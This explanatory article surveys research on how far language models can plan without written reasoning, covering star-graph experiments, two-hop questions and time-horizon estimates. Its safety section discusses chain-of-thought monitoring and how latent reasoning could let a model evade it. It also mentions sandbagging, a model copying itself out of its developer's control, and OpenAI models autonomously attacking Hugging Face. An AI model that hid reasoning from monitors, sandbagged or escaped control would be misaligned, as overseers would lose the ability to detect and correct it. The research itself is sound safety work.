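# Measuring How Far Language Models Can Plan Without Writing Out Their Reasoning

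## What it means to plan without written steps

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most current models write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, and much of their skill at mathematics and programming depends on doing so. Researchers also test these models without written reasoning, requiring an immediate answer, to learn how many dependent steps the network can work through internally and, above all, how far ahead it can plan. A model's planning horizon is the greatest depth or length of problem it solves under these conditions, by a stated criterion of success. Figures for recent models range from a handful of steps in a puzzle to roughly half an hour of human work. These figures seem to conflict partly because researchers count different things.

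### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part. Attention copies information into each position from the positions before it, so in a sentence about Nikola Tesla, the numbers for "died" come to include information about Tesla. The feedforward part then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token.

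A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers, which produces the next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes. In the usual design, every pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict.

Some models run their layers more than once in a single pass, a design called a looped transformer. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1 and through the same 22 layers again, which makes 44 layer applications in one pass. Press reports say that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also loops. Raschka thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,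 has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping means that one pass can contain more computation in one model than in another, but a fixed number of loops still limits the computation per pass.

The ceiling matters because some computations depend on the results of others. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result computed in a high layer can feed the layers above it, at the same position and at later ones, but an ordinary transformer has no internal route from there back down to a low layer. If the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom, and every layer can work on it. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, its chain of thought (CoT), thus serves as working memory that the model can extend for as long as it keeps writing,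 and a no-CoT test removes that memory.

### One question, answered both ways

The answer to the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is radon, because the inventor Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86. A model that can write out its reasoning first will produce something like "Tesla died aged 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon." By the time it has to produce the word "radon", the number 86 is already in the text, so it only has to recall the name of element 86. Writing splits the problem into two easy ones, and the model gets separate forward passes for each.

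If the model can't write out its steps, the first token of its reply has to be "radon" or the beginning of it, so all the work must happen within one stack of layers. The lower layers have to work out the inner question from the words about Tesla, age and death. A later layer has to supply the answer, 86, as a pattern of numbers rather than text. Layers above that have to treat the pattern as an atomic number and find the element's name, early enough for the top layers to convert the name into a token. Some of this can happen before the end of the prompt, for example at the closing bracket, but that doesn't allow more steps in sequence, because every position has the same layers and results pass only from lower layers to higher ones.

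Researchers call each lookup a hop and the unstated 86 the bridge entity, so this is a two-hop question. A model may know both facts and still miss the answer, for instance because it works out 86 in a layer above those that store the link from 86 to radon. Subramani, who tested Astra on longer questions of this type, suspects that looping helps for roughly this reason, since a second pass through the layers gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact stored low down. Outsiders cannot check this guess on a model whose design OpenAI keeps private. The answer "radon" also doesn't show how the network reached it, because a lucky guess would produce the same token.

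Written steps store results, and they also let a model reject a failed attempt and try another. Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. A reasoning model tries 5 and 5, writes down that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. A network that must answer immediately can't write down the failed attempt. It has to test several pairs in parallel, find the right pair more directly, or catch and correct the mistake in its remaining layers.

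### Latent reasoning and undisclosed text

The unwritten route to radon is an example of latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation inside the network's activations (the numbers that pass between layers) with no intermediate step written out. It is easily confused with a hidden chain of thought, which many commercial models write out but the company does not show. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to shield the text from pressure to supervise it. Such supervision might have taught the model to keep objectionable thoughts out of the text. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on it.

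The terminology is confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as able to produce "a long internal chain of thought" before they respond. "Internal" here means that the model writes this text before its reply. The model still generates the text one token per pass, and OpenAI's staff and monitoring software can read it.

A user can't tell the two cases apart, because in both the model pauses and then gives a short answer. But a model that writes hidden reasoning text can make thousands of passes over a problem and carry results from each into the next, so anyone who mistook its score for latent reasoning would greatly overestimate what the network can do without that text. Testers therefore try to turn the text off and then check that it stayed off. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) set the "reasoning effort" of GPT-5.4,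 an OpenAI model from March 2026, to none. Subramani instructed Astra to give its final answer on the first token, and confirmed that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples.

### Planning, recall and execution

Planning here means choosing a first move by its later consequences. Suppose five roads lead out of a junction. Each runs through several villages without a turning, and only one road ends at the harbour. The signs at the junction name only the next village. To choose the right road, a driver with a map has to trace the roads to their ends, or trace back from the harbour, before the first turn. After that turn, the driver has no more choices to plan, because every village has one exit.

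Xu and colleagues use an abstract version of this layout, a "star graph" with equally long branches, and ask the model only for the first node on the right branch. Naming the rest of the path would make the answer longer but no harder. In other tasks too, output length is a poor guide to planning depth. A long, correct output can come from recall, as when a model recites a famous speech, or from following a route that its first choice has already settled, and neither shows that the model looked ahead. A test of planning therefore has to place the difficulty in a choice that only later events can justify.

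By this standard, the Tesla question does not test planning, because its wording fixes the order of the lookups and leaves the model no alternatives to compare. It does test whether the model can use one unwritten result to obtain the next, which unwritten planning requires. Experiments on chained facts therefore belong in the same discussion as experiments on graphs, although a model that succeeds at chained facts may still fail on graphs.

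Xu and colleagues also distinguish discovering a strategy from executing it. A network might execute a planning procedure well once trained to use it, yet never discover that procedure if its only feedback is whether the final answer was right. A low score can therefore mean either that the network didn't discover a strategy or that it couldn't execute one.

### Steps, hops and minutes

Researchers report planning horizons in three units. The first is the lookahead step, which on a graph is one more link that the model must trace between the start and the target before it can choose. The prompt lists every link, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and each step repeats the same operation. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did detectably better than random guessing at up to seven steps.

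A hop is one lookup in a chain where each lookup depends on the previous answer, so the Tesla question has two hops. The prompt for these questions usually leaves out the facts, and the model has to recall them from training, so a hop through an obscure fact may be harder than one through a famous fact. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra manages four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed two or three.

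The third unit is human working time. Testers measure how long people take on each problem and fit a curve to the model's success rate against that time. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses one half. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra on a much wider mix of tasks. That guess depends heavily on assumptions about tasks longer than any in the test. The raw fit gave two and a half hours, and adding ten imaginary long benchmarks, each with a score of zero, lowered it to about 19 minutes.

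These units can't be converted into one another. To answer one of Subramani's questions, a model must identify Albert Einstein's birth city, the longest river flowing through it, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, the inventor for whom that capital's airport is named, and finally the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Astra answered correctly in 4 of 20 attempts. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes. So a model whose horizon is supposedly 15 minutes or more can fail on a two-minute problem.

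Results can vary widely between tasks even when they are measured in the same unit. Astra made no errors on a task called N-hop lookup at up to ten hops, which is twice what Subramani found with rarer facts. Its time horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number-grid puzzle. Such a gap is plausible because human minutes measure total labour, and a network can do much of that labour in parallel. Twenty separate sums take a person twenty times as long as one, but a network can work on them at the same time because none depends on another. If each sum needs the previous result, the network has to do them in order, and its depth starts to matter. Measuring in minutes doesn't distinguish these two cases. Counting steps or hops does, but we learn little from those counts about the mixed problems that people actually give to models.

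### Why people measure it

The main reason to measure planning without written steps is safety. A developer can have a second program check a model's chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that this works better in practical settings than watching the model's actions alone. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, one expert told Fortune (2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was among the few ways to piece together what had happened. But such reading is a dependable check only if models have to write down hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a mere propensity to think out loud, which can fade or give way to concealment. Necessity is a firmer basis for monitoring because, if sabotage or escape takes long planning and the network cannot do that planning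 internally, some of the plan must appear in the text. They add that the text might still be unreadable, or look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere, and that some serious harms may need little reasoning.

No-CoT tests examine whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task. In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans chose two-hop questions because the skill is so basic that a model fundamentally lacking it would have to reason in writing on many complex tasks. The hope that models will need to write out their reasoning, where people can monitor it, has weakened. Pachocki lists models' growing ability to do without verbalised reasoning among three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on reading it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues write in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that such advances already cast doubt on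 the future of this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it points to Astra's greater control over what it writes, which is a separate problem from latent reasoning.

How worrying a given horizon is depends on how much unwritten reasoning a dangerous act requires, and there is very little evidence about that. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, takes zero to three hops, and that a model would need a great many to copy itself out of its developer's control. If the first guess is about right, Astra's horizon already exceeds what simple sandbagging requires.

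## The view that training causes the failures on star graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argued that standard training can keep a model from learning a planning strategy that its network could carry out. They designed a planning problem that models should solve easily, showed that models trained the standard way fail at it, and then got one of the same networks to solve it by changing only the training. Other researchers have since reproduced the failure and found more ways to avoid it, but they disagree about its cause.

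### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the star graph has k branches, each with m nodes after the start, and the model has to write the whole path from the start to the goal at the end of one branch. Here is a graph with k = 2 and m = 3:

```
       12 → 68 → 50
     ↗
  31
     ↘
       77 → 24 → 93
```

The model doesn't see the drawing. Its prompt lists the six links in random order and then names the start and the goal:

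```
24→93   31→12   68→50   77→24   31→77   12→68
start 31, goal 50
```

The correct answer is 31, 12, 68, 50. Only the choice of 12 is hard, because each later step has only one link to follow. Two links leave node 31 and neither leads directly to 50, so a solver has to follow both branches to their ends or, with less work, trace the path back from the goal. The link into 50 comes from 68, the one into 68 comes from 12, and 12 is next to the start.

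On a graph with k branches, a model that picks the first node at random and then follows the links will be right one time in k. An accuracy of 50% with two branches, or 20% with five, therefore suggests that the model did no planning. Every graph has new random labels, so the model can't succeed by remembering answers.

### How teacher forcing creates a shortcut

Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a training text from the true text before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. In the example, this produces three prediction problems: predicting 12 from the prompt and 31; 68 from the prompt and 31, 12; and 50 from the prompt and 31, 12, 68.

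To predict 68 or 50, the model only has to find the link that starts with the latest number and copy the number at the other end. Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily. The lookup fails only for the first node after the start, because two links begin with 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Here the cue is the correct previous node, which the model is given during training but has to predict for itself in a test.

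Training corrects a network according to its errors. Once the lookup gets the later nodes right, almost all the remaining corrections come from the first node. Tracing back from the goal takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup leads to an unrelated number, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a completely wrong one. If the network had ten possible operations at each of four steps, it would have to find one sequence among 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that under certain assumptions the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also acknowledge an exception that fits their own task fairly well. Every backward step on a star graph is the same operation, so a network biased towards repeating one operation would have only ten candidates to test.

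Their argument differs from the older complaint that a language model's small errors accumulate over a long answer. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. On star graphs, the model makes its mistake at the first choice. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small transformer rarely went wrong afterwards, even on paths of length 40.

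### What the first experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models: a small transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, both trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model pretrained on ordinary text. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape, so the test graphs were no deeper or larger than the training graphs. All three models learned to reproduce the training answers but performed at about chance on the new graphs, finding the right path 48–50% of the time with two branches, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten.

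To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the trained models a random first node and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed that node's branch to its end at least about 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then tried two remedies. In teacherless training, they replaced the true answer in the model's input with copies of a meaningless token, but still scored the model on every node of the path. The model then had no previous node to look up and had to work out each node from the prompt. In reversed training, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the path from the goal back to the start, so that every node followed from a single lookup. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as the percentage of paths it got entirely right:

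| Graph | Standard training | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, m = 4 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| k = 2, m = 19 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| k = 5, m = 4 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| k = 10, m = 4 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| k = 20, m = 4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The reversed column provides little evidence about latent planning, because a path written backwards is in effect a chain of thought, with one lookup per forward pass. The teacherless column is much better evidence, because the network had no answer text to rely on and had to trace the branch internally to name the first node. GPT-2 Large did this even on branches of nine nodes, scoring 98.8% with k = 2. Its 50% under standard training was therefore not a limit on what the network could compute.

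Teacherless training didn't always work. GPT-2 Large scored zero on branches of 19 nodes and on graphs with 20 branches. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba never did. In most of these cases the model couldn't fit even its training examples. The failures may reflect a limit of the network or another problem with training, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first node. Its accuracy stayed at chance, with 50.2% on graphs with two branches and 18.9% on graphs with five. The model fails even without the shortcut to distract it, because the first node alone is too little to learn from. Asking only for the first node removes the shortcut, but it also removes the later nodes, which could have helped the model learn to trace the branch.

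### Frydenlund's replies

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and asked why the goal alone is so hard to learn from. Part of the difficulty came from how the prompt represents the graph. Frydenlund kept each branch's links together and in order, shuffled only the branches, and put the start and goal before the graph. The standard architecture for language models learned this version with teacher forcing in all 11 runs, for every k from two to five, on branches of four nodes. With the start and goal after the graph, the success rate was 100% for two branches but only 9% for four or five. The order matters because each position can draw only on earlier ones, so if the goal comes last, the network must process the links before it has any information about which node to look for.

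This success is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Frydenlund (2025) later pointed out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that a model can solve graphs with intact branches by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. When Frydenlund shuffled all the links, the standard architecture failed every time.

Other architectures did better on fully shuffled links. Frydenlund trained an encoder-decoder, in which every prompt token can draw on every other, and added copies of each training graph with a different goal. It learned the task with teacher forcing in up to 45% of runs with three branches, but in none with four or five. An encoder-only model, which drops the one-way restriction entirely, succeeded in 91–100% of runs once it had more layers. Frydenlund also proved that the standard architecture can represent a solution, by writing one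 in RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, though training may never find the weights for it.

In 2025 Frydenlund got the standard architecture to learn the task with fully shuffled links. The models were tiny, with eight layers, and each saw 100 million examples, with new graphs throughout. Without further changes they failed in all five runs, even on graphs of only nine nodes. Several quite different changes then made the task learnable. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached at least 95% accuracy, first for k = 2 and then for k = 5:

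| Change | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | not run |
| List each branch's links in order, mixed with other branches' links | 100 / 60 | 100 / 0 | 40 / not run |
| Hide some of the earlier answer nodes during training | 60 / 80 | 60 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Train the model to rank all the nodes still to come | 100 / 80 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 |
| Train mostly on branching trees, test on star graphs | 100 / 100 | 60 / 60 | 80 / 0 |
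| Pick the goal from anywhere on the branch during training | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 | not run |
| Mix branch lengths, up to the length shown | 100 / 100 | 60 / 0 | 40 / 0 |

Frydenlund argues that models fail because standard training gives them too much help. The model is given the correct previous node, and the prompt contains the link from that node to the next, so training on the later nodes teaches it only to look up that link, not to trace a branch. This partly agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan, but Frydenlund denies that a model has to avoid the shortcut to learn the task. The last two rows of the table are good evidence for this, because those models learn the task with the shortcut intact.

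According to Frydenlund, the changes all expose the model to smaller versions of the problem. If the goal in the example were 68 instead of 50, the model would need only one step back to find the 12. Having learned that, it could build up to two steps. Standard training on star graphs offers no intermediate cases, because the goal is always at the end of a branch and all branches have the same length. A researcher who trains a model at one fixed depth therefore withholds the easier cases from which it might have learned the hard one, and should be cautious about calling its failure a limit.

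Frydenlund also questions whether the difficulty has anything to do with planning. In one experiment, the models had to write out the first and last node of every branch before answering. They learned to list the first nodes but couldn't match them to the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Matching them only requires following a chain, without making any choices, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the branch. For measuring a planning horizon, this is partly a disagreement about what to call planning, since a count of lookahead steps is meant to measure how far a model can follow a chain without writing it down.

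None of Frydenlund's fixes works at every size. The ranking method came closest. It succeeded in every run at m = 11 with two or three branches, but at m = 14 it succeeded in 60% of runs with two branches and in none with three. Frydenlund advises against using star graphs to compare new planning methods or as a stand-in for search in ordinary text.

### Other training objectives and other data

Small differences in data explain some of the conflicting results. When Frydenlund varied the goal but otherwise used roughly the original conditions, including a fixed set of training graphs, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under the new conditions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) makes a similar observation. Its experiments used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, which is harder than using new graphs in every batch. Two earlier methods did worse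 in these experiments than in the papers that introduced them.

The training objective matters too. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small transformers to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one. On graphs with two branches and half a million training examples, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. In the test the model still wrote one token at a time, so it had no extra computation for planning. The researchers then analysed a two-layer network on a very small star graph and saw it trace the path backward. The first layer attended to the goal, and the second found the node that led to it.

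Huang and colleagues also tried trees that fork at every node, where the next node can't be determined from the previous one alone. On these trees, standard next-token training began to work, and it improved with more data and larger models. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that the shortcut does harm. But training models to predict several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

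Training a model to predict several tokens at once does not guarantee success either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two versions of this method failed on a graph with five branches and a path length of five. The only model with perfect accuracy was trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens, an objective much like Frydenlund's ranking method. These findings limit what we can infer about commercial models from the original failure, because some developers no longer rely on next-token training alone. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used a form of multi-token prediction.

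### Learning to search on more varied graphs

Star graphs are unusually uniform. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) tested how far small transformers could look ahead when trained on close to ideal data. The prompt described a network of one-way links, a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal without writing out any steps. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing branch, whichever is shorter.

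Randomly generated graphs are poor training material because most of them need a lookahead of only one or two. So Saparov and colleagues built a balanced set in which every lookahead was equally common. To make a graph with a lookahead of ten, they laid a chain of ten links from start to goal and added competing branches of ten or eleven links. They then added a chain leading into the start, so that the model couldn't identify the start as the only node with nothing before it. They also added nodes with random links, so that counting the links at each node wouldn't help. Finally, they shuffled the labels.

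A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these examples, with at most 41 nodes per graph, was almost perfect on new graphs at every lookahead up to 20, the largest that fitted in the prompt. The same architecture did badly at a lookahead of five when trained on the same number of random graphs. Testing only the second model would have suggested that the architecture could look ahead just a few steps, when better training data could take it to 20. However, a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

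Saparov and colleagues then altered the network's attention weights one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, and from these they reconstructed how information moved between nodes. The network searched from all the nodes at once. For each node it stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. For example, in a chain from A to E through B, C and D, if the network has already stored that A leads to C and that C leads to E, one merge is enough to add that A leads to E. The number of links covered can therefore double with every layer, which is how six layers could cover 20 steps. The researchers call this method path-merging, and they found it in almost all the examples they examined but not in an untrained network. The trained network didn't always make the largest merge available, which helps to explain why it generalised so little beyond its training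 depth.

In these main experiments, every token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which standard language models don't allow. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues never tested the standard architecture on star graphs, and attributes their success to the variety of shapes and lengths in their data.

When the researchers trained eight-layer models on 236 million examples, the share of runs in which the model learned the task fell towards zero as they raised the maximum graph size. Larger networks didn't reliably help, and models with the standard one-way architecture had the same problem. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers bigger will not by itself produce robust search. But they worked with very small models and concede that much larger ones, or a different training procedure, might do better.

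In another experiment, models wrote out the search step by step and still struggled as the graphs grew. Each written step needs only a few layers, so a lack of depth can't be the main reason they struggled. This is evidence against attributing the trouble with large graphs to a limit on latent planning. On a star graph, longer branches also add nodes and links to the prompt, so a falling score may partly reflect the size of the graph rather than the number of steps ahead.

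Training on harder examples can also make a model worse. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that had to decide whether two nodes were connected. They proved that a network with L layers can solve graphs up to 3<sup>L</sup> links across, so three layers suffice for 27 links. Training on graphs within that range pushed the network towards a correct general method, while larger graphs pushed it towards a crude rule based on how many links each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed these larger graphs from the training data, standard transformers also learned the general method. A model may therefore fail on problems it could have learned to solve because too many of its training problems were too hard for it.

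### Graphs that the model has memorised

In all these experiments the graph was in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to memorize the graph in its weights. They used one very large star graph and trained the model on its individual links until it knew them all, and on complete paths to some of the branch ends. In the test, the prompt named one of the other ends, and the model had to write the path from the start to that node, which it had never seen in full although it had seen every link.

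Transformers and Mamba both learned this version, even on massive graphs, although they fail on small graphs given in the prompt. This version looks at least as hard as the prompt version, because the model has to recall the links as well as chain them together, and teacher forcing allows the same shortcut for the later nodes. On large graphs, the researchers had to train the model on each link in both directions. For stable results, they also added pause tokens, which carry no content but give the model extra positions for computation.

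Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by how the network stores the graph. They found that during training it had arranged its internal representations of the nodes like a map, so that their similarity reflected their distance in the graph, even for nodes that never appeared together in an example. The network could then find the right first node in roughly one step, by checking which possible first node is closest to the goal. If it stored the links as a lookup table instead, it would have to chain many lookups to find that node, which should be very hard to learn. The researchers can't fully explain why the map forms, since a lookup table would fit the training data equally well.

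A model that can't find a path through a graph in its prompt may still find one through a graph it has memorised, so failing on the prompt isn't evidence that it can't find paths in general. But succeeding on the memorised graph doesn't show that it can trace a long chain when it answers, because it learned much of how distant nodes relate during training, over many updates to its weights. The evidence for these maps comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe results on unwritten reasoning in natural language as mixed. If something similar happens with ordinary facts, a model could answer a question about five linked facts without taking five steps, and its score would not be comparable with a lookahead of five on a new graph.

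## The view that unwritten planning is shallow

Two results on graphs seem hard to reconcile. Under ordinary training, Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did no better than guessing, while Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to look 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues argue that the two experiments tested different things. Saparov's training data mixed shallow graphs with deep ones, so the network could build up from easy cases. Its success shows that a transformer can look that far ahead after helpful training, but not whether a model would find the method by itself if every training problem were equally deep and the only feedback concerned the final answer.

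Xu and colleagues tested that harder case. Their models found a method only for shallow problems, up to three steps for a tiny transformer and five for the best models they could train. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt, reached seven. They conclude that making models bigger does little to deepen the planning a network discovers for itself, which would be good news for anyone who relies on reading models' written reasoning.

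### One node, one depth

Xu and colleagues used much the same prompt as Bachmann and Nagarajan, with random labels and shuffled links, but asked only for the first node on the correct branch, so the model had no later nodes to fill in with the lookup shortcut. They removed any training graph that also appeared in the test. They also trained each copy of a model on graphs of a single shape, with one value of k and one of m, so a model that solved graphs of depth five could not have learned to solve graphs of depth three first during that training.

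The shallowest graphs in the study have m = 3. With m = 2, the node next to the goal is the answer, so a model can find it with a single lookup and no lookahead. With m = 3, the model has to use the result of one lookup to do a second. On the branch 31, 12, 68, 50, it must get from 50 to 68 and then from 68 to the answer, 12. Xu and colleagues count this as three steps because a full trace back to the start crosses three links, although the answer is only two links from the goal.

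On a graph with two branches, a model can follow one branch outward from the start and, if it doesn't end at the goal, name the first node of the other. This still requires following a branch to its end, so success on these graphs shows lookahead, but not whether the model searched from the start or from the goal. With ten branches, a model searching from the start would have to follow many branches, at once or one after another, and tracing back from the goal is much less work.

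### How the study scores a model

Because a guesser's success rate depends on the number of branches, raw accuracy is misleading across graphs of different widths. Xu and colleagues therefore convert it into a skill score:

```
skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)
```

A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. After seeing three solved examples, GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 83% of graphs with two branches and a depth of six, so its skill was (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.66. With ten branches at the same depth, it was right 42% of the time, which gives (0.42 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.36. Scores can fall below zero because a model may name a node that isn't next to the start, while random guessing picks only among the start's neighbours.

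The researchers measure how deep a model can plan with a criterion they call latent planning capacity. They test five values of k (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10) at each depth. A model passes at that depth if, for at least one k, it gets enough graphs right that the probability of doing as well by guessing is at most 0.00001. On a test of 100 graphs with ten branches, 26 right answers are enough. This threshold makes a lucky pass very unlikely, and on a test of that size it can miss a weak ability, but passing it requires little reliability. A capacity of seven therefore means that the model beat guessing for at least one k at a depth of seven, though it may still get many of those graphs wrong.

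### How deep the trained models got

The smallest model was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Xu and colleagues trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned, or trained further, four open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The table gives the number of branch counts, out of five, on which each model beat guessing after training on that exact shape of graph:

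| Model | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 4 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | not run |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

In these results, every model that beat guessing had a skill of at least 0.96, and nearly all the others were close to zero.

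Xu and colleagues present the small transformer's success at depth three as a correction to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who reported complete failure. The correction is modest, because Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only graphs of depth four or more, and the small transformer also fails at depth four.

Larger model size helped much more with breadth than with depth. On graphs with ten branches, the small transformer didn't even learn to name a neighbour of the start. Qwen 2.5-7B, with more than 4,000 times as many parameters, solved those graphs perfectly at depth three but no deeper ones. The size of the graph doesn't explain the failures, although Saparov's experiments had raised that concern. GPT-4o learned to solve graphs with 51 nodes (ten branches, depth five) but failed on graphs with 13 nodes (two branches, depth six).

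The researchers also tested whether more layers, attention heads or width would help the small transformer. They tried 16 and 32 layers, then two, four and eight attention heads (parts of a layer that attend separately) instead of one, then a width of 256 and 512 numbers per token instead of 128. No version learned depth four with any number of branches. Some did worse than the original at depth three. With eight heads, for example, the model failed on graphs with five branches. Quadrupling the number of layers didn't help, which suggests that a shortage of layers was not the obstacle.

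The course of training supports the same conclusion. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which raised their accuracy to the level of guessing. After that, accuracy on new graphs either jumped abruptly to near perfect or stayed flat. In the runs where accuracy stayed flat, the small transformer went on to memorise its training graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan's account would predict this.

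Near the depth limit, the failures are also scattered across branch counts. Qwen3-8B learned depth four with three, four, five and ten branches but not with two. At depth five, Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four and five branches, and GPT-4o failed only with four. If the networks were running out of capacity, they should fail first on the widest graphs. The pattern looks more like luck, with models finding the method in some training runs but not in others.

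### What models can do without special training

Xu and colleagues also tested pretrained models with a prompt alone. They left out Qwen 2.5-7B, which kept explaining its reasoning despite instructions not to. Each cell below gives a model's average skill over the five branch counts, first with no solved examples in the prompt and then with three:

| Model | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
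| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.01 / 0.00 | −0.01 / −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.01 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.19 / 0.63 |

By the capacity criterion, GPT-4o reached a depth of four without examples. GPT-5.4 reached five without examples and seven with them, and failed at eight either way. Xu and colleagues stress how small this gain is given how much general ability improved. But the criterion records only the deepest success, so it hides much of the improvement in average scores. At depth five without examples, GPT-4o scored at chance, while GPT-5.4 scored about halfway between chance and perfect. Giving GPT-5.4 three examples closed most of the remaining gap.

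GPT-5.4's scores also decline gradually, unlike those of the trained models, so the seven may not measure quite the same thing as the five. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues treat its prompted score as a lower limit on what fine-tuning could achieve, because fine-tuning matched or beat prompting in every model they could train. But outsiders don't know what was in GPT-5.4's training data. If it included path-finding problems of many depths, the model didn't have to discover the method under the same conditions as the others.

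Evidence from a simpler task suggests that pretraining alone can leave a model with almost no latent reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. In seven short sentences, the prompt gave three people's birth years, said three times that one person was born in the same year as another, and asked for someone's birth year. To answer, the model had to find the right same-year statement and then look up the year. No model reliably beat guessing, which is right a third of the time, although they were almost perfect when the year was stated directly. *Physics of Language Models* treats this as a skill that emerges late and may well appear in larger models with more training. GPT-4o's prompted scores on star graphs fit that expectation.

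### Finding a method and carrying it out

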